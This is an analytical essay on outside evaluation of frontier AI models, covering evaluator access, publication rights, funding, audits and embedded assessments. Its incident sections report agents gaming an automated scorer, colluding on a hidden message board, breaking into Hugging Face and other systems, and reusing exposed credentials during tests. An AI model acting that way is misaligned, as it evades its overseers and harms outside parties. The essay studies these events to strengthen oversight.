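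Z.ai, which makes GLM-4.6, reported the most generous terms for outside evaluators. But the only evaluator it named was an academy under a Chinese government ministry, and it later released GLM-5 without first commissioning any outside testing.

The table also shows the best access that any evaluator had, but Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as the public. Only a few had seen a model's chain of thought, sometimes just as a fixed set of examples.

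Access has improved for some evaluators. OpenAI says METR and Apollo have used its models' reasoning in their evaluations since GPT-5, and METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought through the interface. White-box access has changed less. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box evaluation on a closed model, and METR's list of what it received for Sol does not include activations.

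Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, based on their reading of the European code of practice. Even the lowest would give evaluators a version of the model without refusals, its chain of thought, some internal information and at least 20 business days. None of the arrangements in the table clearly meets all of these conditions.

Ordinary technical limits can also ruin an evaluation. Testers told Axios that they often shared a single capped interface with other teams and quickly reached the limit. A team that ran 71 hacking tasks five times each, using all of UK AISI's budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, would need about 18 billion tokens. Under a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, this would take six days. If four teams shared that limit equally, it would take 25 days, which is longer than the maximum of two to three weeks that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

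Brundage and colleagues list other problems, such as software faults that appear only after hours of testing. Some developers switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are busy and don't tell the evaluators, who may then publish a low score for a model they weren't testing.

### Permission to publish

Outsiders who test an unreleased model usually sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. Under one, testers may publish non-commercial research if it discloses no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the contract's terms, the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date, and anything testers create or discover by using that version.

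This gives OpenAI the most control over some of the most informative results. OpenAI does not normally release versions without refusals, so under this clause the results from testing such a version stay confidential even after the ordinary model is released. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be obsolete.

According to a note to METR's report on Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. The two organisations informally understood that the review was only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it supports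 trying out such arrangements before making them more formal.

METR's statement is good evidence that OpenAI did not distort this report, but weaker evidence about outside testing in general, because readers see only the reports that developers have approved. If a developer blocked a report, the evaluator might not be allowed to say so. A modest improvement would be to let evaluators always disclose that they tested a model, what access they had and whether the developer withheld any of their conclusions. The AEF-1 standard already calls for disclosing any limits on access or publication.

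Google kept more control over the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Google did not name the testers, so readers could not ask them whether they agreed with the reports.

### Dependence on goodwill

An informal understanding protects an evaluator only as long as the developer honours it. Lawrence Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for outside evaluators, also worry that testers may avoid or soften critical findings to keep access to future models.

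Neither account includes a case in which this happened, and METR was willing to publish its findings about Sol's cheating. The pressure may have more effect before testing starts, when evaluators decide how much access to request and whether to object to a one-week window. It would also explain why testers complained to Axios anonymously. Evaluators also can't count on continued access. UK AISI, for example, did not get Mythos 5.1 before release.

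Evaluators also need to keep some things secret from developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that it is hard to fully trust an evaluation without this secrecy. A developer that can read the test questions could train its next model on them, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't. Google and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they do not keep evaluators' inputs or the model's replies. OpenAI offers the same on request, where technically possible.

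### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Theft of the weights would be very serious, but it is probably the easiest danger to guard against because evaluators rarely need their own copy. They can train a model or examine its activations through a suitable interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some information can still leak. For example, researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture.

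Trade secrets are harder to protect, since evaluators can't forget what they learned at one company before they start work at a competitor. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An evaluation organization could likewise assign some staff to a single developer, but it would need more people.

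The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information necessary, and only after they have shown they can protect it. This is reasonable for something like a list of security weaknesses. But the developer usually decides which internal documents are necessary, and evaluators can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

Technology may eventually allow evaluations that expose neither the model to the evaluator nor the test to the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI ran such an evaluation using protected areas of Nvidia chips. So far, these trials have used only small models that were not in commercial use.

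Accidents during outside testing have given developers another reason for caution. OpenAI (2026) reported two in August 2026. In the first, UK AISI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters and given it internet access for a hacking exercise. Sol registered accounts with outside services and reused a login token that another company's agent had left exposed. The institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. In the second, the security firm Irregular had accidentally left a test connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

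To prevent such accidents, evaluators need better isolation, clearer instructions for the model and monitoring that can stop a test quickly. Confidentiality agreements do not help with this. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, which could make tests safer or just lead it to refuse more requests. These accidents are a weak argument for keeping tests in-house, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

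Staff time and release dates are also real constraints. Someone at the developer has to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this and using standard procedures. But the developer can give evaluators more time before a release only by providing the model earlier or releasing it later, whatever security measures are in place.

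Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers could already let evaluators see token probabilities and train models further. This seems right for most models, since customers have been able to fine-tune GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. An unreleased model may be more dangerous than GPT-4o, but evaluators are fewer and easier to vet than paying customers.

### What an audit could establish

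Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of whole companies as well as tests of individual models. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how thorough an audit is and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, with an interface to several versions and some internal information | These tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and undisclosed models |
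| 2: moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, safety documents and staff | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
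| 4: very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a company says it has no stronger model in internal use. A level 1 auditor would largely have to accept this. A level 2 auditor could interview staff and check records of how the company used its computers, but might still miss a secret project. A level 3 auditor could account for all the large training runs and would probably find such a project. Level 4 is for cases where even level 3 is not enough, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

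Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models one of the first level 1 audits. In January 2026, they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of that year with some investment, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027.

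The higher levels mainly help an auditor find out whether a company is mistaken or lying. They help less when the company is honest but the evidence is ambiguous, as METR found in its October investigation of Anthropic.

### Standing agreements

Developers and evaluators could save time by agreeing on general terms once and adding a short appendix for each model. Charnock and colleagues expect shared standards to shorten negotiations, but they don't estimate by how much. Suppose a full negotiation takes 15 business days and an appendix takes two. With 12 releases a year, as many as Anthropic made in 2026, negotiating a separate contract for each would take 12 × 15 = 180 business days. One full negotiation and 11 appendices would take 15 + 11 × 2 = 37.

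Evaluators would not gain 143 days of testing, because lawyers can negotiate while the developer is still training the model. Established evaluators would also gain less than newcomers. METR already described its confidentiality agreement for Sol as "standard".

The larger benefit of a standing agreement may be the evaluator's independence. The developer and evaluator would settle the right to publish before either knew the results. If the agreement also guaranteed access to future models, the developer could not easily withdraw that access after a critical report.

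### Testing without an invitation

Anyone can test a public model, but doing so may break the developer's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues warn that rules against misuse can also deter people testing for misuse in good faith, who fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

Some tests work better when the developer hasn't invited the researcher to run them. For example, an attacker might split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts. To find out whether the developer would notice, a researcher has to behave like an attacker. If the developer gives the researcher special treatment, the test no longer measures how well the developer catches real attackers.

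Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour" that would protect outside evaluators from lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, evaluators would have to test in good faith, report their findings responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this protection without a new law, as many software companies do for people who report security flaws.

A safe harbour would not give researchers access to unreleased models, chains of thought or internal documents. A developer's promise also couldn't protect a researcher whose test damaged somebody else's systems, as happened in Irregular's accident.

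Invited auditors may need legal protection too. A company whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the auditor, which usually has far less money. Auditors might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny would be most useful. But if the law protected auditors too broadly, a careless one could approve a dangerous system and face no consequences. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would ensure that the auditor, the developer or both are liable for harm.

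## Who pays for evaluation, and are there enough people and computers to do it?

Longer testing windows, deeper access and separate staff for each developer would require more evaluators. The organisations that need them must compete with developers for the same small group of experts, with far less money.

### Budgets on each side

UK AISI says it receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. Not all of them test new models, because the institute also studies how to control AI systems, how AI influences people and how society can prepare for AI. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This would raise its annual funding by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

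The American centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April it hired a director and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. The government also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A centre this small will struggle to replace them quickly. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

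Older figures give only a rough idea of the size of other evaluators. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but most of its work is regulation rather than testing. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. This comparison lacks current figures for METR and Apollo Research.

Developers spend far more than government evaluators. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of UK AISI's £66 million in two to three days and CAISI's $10 million in less than seven hours. Most of OpenAI's money went on building models, so these figures don't compare safety budgets, but evaluators compete with that spending when they hire.

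### Hiring

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Most of the institute's offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. At the upper end of the scale, almost half the salary is a "technical allowance" added to basic pay.

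On these terms, 100 people in the middle of the scale would cost about £13 million a year including pensions, or a fifth of the institute's annual funding. Another £1 million would pay for seven or eight more, but it would not help the institute match a much higher offer from a developer unless the government also raised the top of the scale. The limit on individual salaries may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the total budget.

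Hiring is also slow. Applicants for the job had to pass a screening interview, a take-home test and three more interviews. The successful candidate then needed security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in the UK. The institute considers people of any nationality, but the residence rule makes it hard to recruit an experienced evaluator from California.

Clearance should also help staff design more realistic tests, because it lets them see secret information about real attacks. The team that advertised the job works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But each extra requirement, including the institute's conditions on where candidates have lived, shrinks the pool, and biologists who understand both dangerous pathogens and language models are already rare.

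A government can instead get specialist tests from outside. In October, CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, produced its first benchmark, DualChem. It should help government agencies judge the risks AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This is a sensible way for a small centre to get expertise it can't afford to employ, but specialist firms often have ties to developers. Meta, for instance, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

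At METR, some of the same people work on several projects. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's own document. METR also investigated the pace of Anthropic's research that month. In November, two of the three were among the 11 contributors to METR's update on AI research abilities, by Kinniment and colleagues. An evaluator that relies on a few senior people may have to give one developer less attention if two need a careful assessment at the same time.

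### Computing

Some evaluations now cost enough to take up a noticeable share of a government body's budget. A long attempt at one of UK AISI's hacking tasks costs about $10, so running all 71 tasks enough times to catch rare successes would cost over $100,000 per model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together make about 20 main releases a year. Running this one set of tests, which covers only hacking, on all of them would cost over $2 million, or a fifth of CAISSI's annual budget.

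Longer tasks cost more. If a task that takes a person a week needs 2 billion tokens, one attempt would cost at least $400 at the price UK AISI paid. Ten attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $200,000. The institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

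This makes a yearly budget hard to plan. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. If token use grows at least as fast as task length, tests near the limit of a model's ability would need at least ten times as many tokens by the end of the budget year. Falling prices would offset some of the increase, but a government that sets its budget a year ahead has to guess how much.

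Public supercomputers can help evaluate only some models. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British computing facilities. It can use them to study models that anyone can download, but not to run Claude or GPT-6, whose weights stay on their developers' servers. To test those models, AISI has to use the developers' computers, which requires either a large budget for tokens or free access.

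The free credits that three outside researchers used in their six-day investigation at OpenAI were worth about two weeks of CAISSI's entire budget.

Evaluators also have to spend money on security. In March attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used to run public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it increased its spending on security. Such spending leaves a small evaluator with less money for testing, but developers are unlikely to give deeper access to an organisation with weak security.

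### Payment and influence

A developer can influence an evaluator it pays without asking for a favourable result, because the evaluator knows the developer will decide whether to hire it again. Giving evaluators free computing creates a milder version of the same problem, because a developer may give many credits for tests it finds useful and few for a test that could delay a release.

METR has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and credits. OpenAI said in its 2025 account of external testing that it offers outside assessors payment or subsidised use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Making payment independent of results removes the most direct incentive to report favourable ones, but evaluators still have an interest in winning the next contract.

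In September Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

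Accenture is large enough to lose one client's fee with little harm, unlike a small non-profit. But it also sells consulting work that uses Claude, so its relationship with Anthropic involves more than the fee. In accounting, clients normally pay for their own audits. The law requires those audits, auditors follow common standards, and in the United States a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies. Stanciuc notes that the new AI evaluations have no such standards yet.

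Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent either. In September, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

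The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, since Anthropic gives METR access voluntarily. The social ties are a real conflict too, but strict rules against them would exclude some of the people best able to find faults in a frontier model, because in a field this small they often know the people who built it. METR could keep staff with close ties off particular assessments if it had enough other experts to do them. This is another reason a shortage of people makes evaluators less independent.

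Donations are only a partial solution, because evaluators rely on a few large donors, some of whom have a financial stake in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the biggest funders of AI safety, both invested early in Anthropic. Even if such a donor never interferes, an evaluator that depends on one has a conflict of interest to disclose.

### A shared fund

With pooled funding, developers, governments and donors would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. No contributor would be large enough to threaten the evaluators by leaving, and developers would have no seats on the board.

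Suppose the fund needs $20 million a year. Five developers pay $2 million each, governments pay $6 million and donors pay $4 million. If a developer leaves after a critical report, the fund loses 10% of its income. An evaluator that got 60% of its income from that developer would probably have to lay off staff.

Even with a limit on each contribution, the five developers in this example pay half the total and share an interest in quick and lenient testing. The fund would therefore need rules that stop them acting together, such as fixed contributions they can't withdraw during the year. Contributions could also rise with the number of models each developer releases, so that funding grows with the amount of testing needed.

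Basic audits would be a small expense for developers. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, separately auditing each of the roughly 20 main releases a year would cost $6–12 million in total, less than OpenAI spent on research every eight hours in 2025. Cost therefore does little to explain why developers don't pay for more outside testing.

A fund could not make developers hand over their models, though. A developer could pay its share and still give evaluators one week.

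### Using AI to evaluate AI

Evaluators already automate much of the routine work. Software starts the tests, records what the model does and scores tasks with checkable answers. Language models search transcripts for cheating, write jailbreaks and grade replies.

Shared software saves each evaluator from having to build this equipment. UK AISI's Inspect, which is free for anyone to use, divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a scorer. An evaluator can run the same tasks on a new model by changing one setting, or replace the scorer without rewriting the rest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They argue that continued government support for it would significantly lower costs for new firms and give them a supply of staff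 who already know the software.

Evaluators who use Inspect must still come up with a good set of tasks, however, and judge whether a failure reflects the model's limits or a fault in the test. These parts of the job take the most expertise, and models did badly when METR tested them on designing evaluations.

The remaining human work limits how much automation can help. If AI takes over a share f of the work, the same staff can do 1/(1 − f) times as many evaluations. Automating half the work doubles their output, and automating 80% multiplies it by five. If the last 20% is expert judgement, they can't exceed five times their original output, however fast the software is.

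People also have to check the automated graders. Checking for common errors takes little time. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. At five minutes per verdict, the work takes 25 hours.

Rare failures are much harder to check for. If 20 of 100,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour and an automated grader finds 15 of them, an expert can quickly confirm those 15. But a random sample of 300 from the rest has only about a 1.5% chance of including one of the five the grader missed. Planted cases can help, but they may be easier to spot than real ones. Evaluators also need to know that the grader is trustworthy, which is harder if it comes from the same developer as the model under test.

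Automation is still one of the best investments evaluators can make, particularly for repeating old tests on new models. It lets scarce experts concentrate on unclear cases and new tests, but it works much less well as a replacement for them.

### What more money could not buy quickly

A larger budget would quickly pay for more attempts, better security and higher salaries, but adding trained staff would take longer. Suppose a team of ten experienced evaluators hires ten beginners, who produce nothing for three months and each take up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The team's output would fall by 20% for those months before doubling. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release three or four models in that time.

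Hiring experienced people avoids most of the training, but if they come from another evaluator, the field gains little. If they come from a developer, they bring useful knowledge of how frontier models work, but also the conflicts of interest that METR's critics worry about. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn UK AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset, by taking on work such as funding research. If the government gave the institute more duties along with more money, its staff could end up with no more time for testing.

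Nor can money shorten a laboratory trial. If one takes eight weeks and a developer allows three, no budget will complete it before release.

Funding is therefore most useful when it arrives well before the models to be tested. With funding guaranteed for several years, an evaluator could train staff, obtain clearances and build tests in advance, and keep some people free for unexpected releases. The evaluator would sometimes be paying those people when they had no urgent work, as fire services do to have a crew available when a fire starts. This can look like waste in an annual budget.

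## Does testing just before public release come too late?

More money and staff help little if evaluators start work after a model has begun to cause harm. Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During this time, a model may write code, run experiments, and help to train and monitor other models.

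METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists dangers that don't depend on release. Someone could steal the model's weights, an insider could misuse the model, or the model could act against its developer. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones earlier.

Testing just before release is early enough for some dangers. Customers can't use a model to plan a biological attack until they have access to it, so a test the week before release could prevent that harm, but it couldn't prevent someone from stealing the model three months earlier.

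In July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," according to Axios. He argued that a smart model with the wrong aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. This is convincing for models that misbehave on their own initiative, but too sweeping for misuse by customers, which still depends mostly on whether the model is released.

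Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't tell how the company responds to a warning or whether it monitors all internal use of the model.

Internal use can also reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. When staff began limited use of it, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

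### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest example of harm before release is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

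Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The exchanges started on 8 July. On 11 July the agents began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. The attacks seem to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. The last significant attack was on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

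The agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, and also compromised login details on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and this continued after 13 July. OpenAI shut down the main model involved and paused some of its frontier training.

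OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model in the attack, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, was a research prototype not intended for release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5%. An evaluation timed to public release would therefore never have covered the prototype, however long the testing lasted. METR published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, the same day that OpenAI gives for the first precursor to the incident.

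This was arguably a failure of containment and monitoring rather than of evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left its cybersecurity safeguards off, as evaluators often do, and its monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing. But outside evaluators normally can't examine a developer's containment or monitoring before release either.

Other developers besides OpenAI had this problem. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, and one of Meta's models compromised another company's systems. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training for the second time in three months. Running more tests earlier would not have prevented these accidents, because they happened during the tests, so developers also need to make the tests safer.

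### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research come to its premises to investigate the attack. They originally had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, making six days in all. The researchers and OpenAI each published a report on 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

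The investigation covered seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed

OpenAI provided the messages and, by the third visit, about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw chains of thought. The researchers spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI staff and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the period they studied.

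They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. They also could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, though they could ask for it. Several important subjects were outside the agreed scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would be enough. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI has made another attack unlikely.

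The researchers also had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model, which was one of the two involved in the attack, made mistakes and tended to describe the attackers too charitably. The researchers did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. At a briefing Gioino attended, Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, called such tools "super, super unreliable".

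The investigation began 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and the public got the report four weeks later. This was quick for an investigation that started without a standing arrangement. Evaluators already working at OpenAI could have started sooner and might have noticed the message boards before the attack.

### METR's warning in May

METR had published a broader warning seven weeks before the attack. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May and assessed whether AI agents might act against the developers that use them internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information, such as how they used these models internally.

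METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people's knowledge. It did not find that such a deployment had happened, or that agents could keep a large one going.

The July attack differed slightly from what METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and they were working on its tests. But hundreds of them cooperated for days on something OpenAI knew nothing about, so METR's conclusion looks sensible in hindsight. METR could warn four companies about the risk, but it could not make them improve their monitoring before the next large experiment.

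The report assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR intended to repeat the assessment. This approach fits the risk better than evaluating each release, because a company's most capable model may be one it never releases. But a periodic report can quickly go out of date. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March, almost four months before the attack.

### Working inside the company

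In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) could see internal models, training environments, monitoring systems, records of agents' actions and incident reports. They could also interview staff and attend meetings. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

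Two pilots took place before the autumn of 2026. In the first, in March, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which would have been very hard to notice from outside. The second was the investigation at OpenAI.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment.

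Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, recommend that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. At a minimum, evaluators would examine how the developer monitors its agents, what restrictions it places on them and whether its models behave as intended. They could see whatever employees doing similar work can see. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer would have to publish its response.

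Continuous work is the most important of these recommendations. If an evaluator visits for two weeks every quarter, staff could use a new model for up to 11 weeks before the next visit. An evaluator who is always there can look at a new model when staff start using it. But quarterly reports are too slow for urgent concerns, so evaluators also need a quicker way to raise them.

### What developers have put in place

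Anthropic was the first to act. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on two of them.

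| Evaluator | Developer | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | A team of six with access to internal tools, publishing its own risk assessments |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
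| METR | OpenAI | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a further test of its monitoring planned |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The size of the METR team at Anthropic comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's pilots allow much deeper work than an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation, but they fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says evaluators' access is much more restricted than an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the evaluators chosen and the subjects they will study, but sees the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Each evaluator gets only the access OpenAI agrees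 it needs for a particular project, which makes it harder to find a problem that nobody thought to include in the project, such as the message boards.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo had already complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion. Apollo could say so because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Without that explanation, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as a sign that there was little to find.

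### Secrets and capture

Developers have good reason to worry about secrets, since an evaluator in the office may overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a period in which they can't work for competitors. An evaluator who can't work for competitors could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to join one. Working on site can also be safer than remote access, because the developer doesn't have to open sensitive systems to the internet.

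But protecting secrets can leave the public with little evidence. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the best evidence from METR's November report, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the removed evidence was important and list what it could and couldn't discuss. That is far better than removing material silently, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

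They would have less reason to do so if evaluators became too close to the companies they study. After months in the same office, evaluators may adopt the staff's assumptions or become reluctant to embarrass them. This is known as capture, and it can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about this pressure. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

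US law makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work with a bank they have supervised. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule, and their organisations could rotate staff between companies. Both measures would be difficult in such a small field. Rotation would also make secrets harder to protect, because it sends people who know one developer's plans to work at another. Using two evaluators from different organisations at each company might be better, since each could notice if the other had become too lenient.

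Charnock and colleagues also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. This might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it would let the developer suppress the reports that matter most. If developers insist on such a clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce when one has used it.

Embedded work also takes experts away from other evaluations. METR's team of six at Anthropic can't spend the same hours testing Google's next model, and Google has no comparable arrangement among those listed above. Until there are more evaluators, examining two developers more closely may leave less time for the others.

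### Testing during training

Evaluators can start testing before a model is finished. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and could give them to outsiders at agreed points. OpenAI's message boards are a good argument for doing this. The company later said that agents had been using them in training since May, about two months before the attack. Someone searching the training records for unexpected communication might have found the boards in time.

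If a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear on any day, evaluators who test a model every four weeks will find it two weeks after it appears, on average, assuming their tests can detect it. Weekly tests would cut the average delay to three or four days but take four times as much work. A practical compromise is to run automated tests often and call in experts when a score rises sharply or the model behaves strangely.

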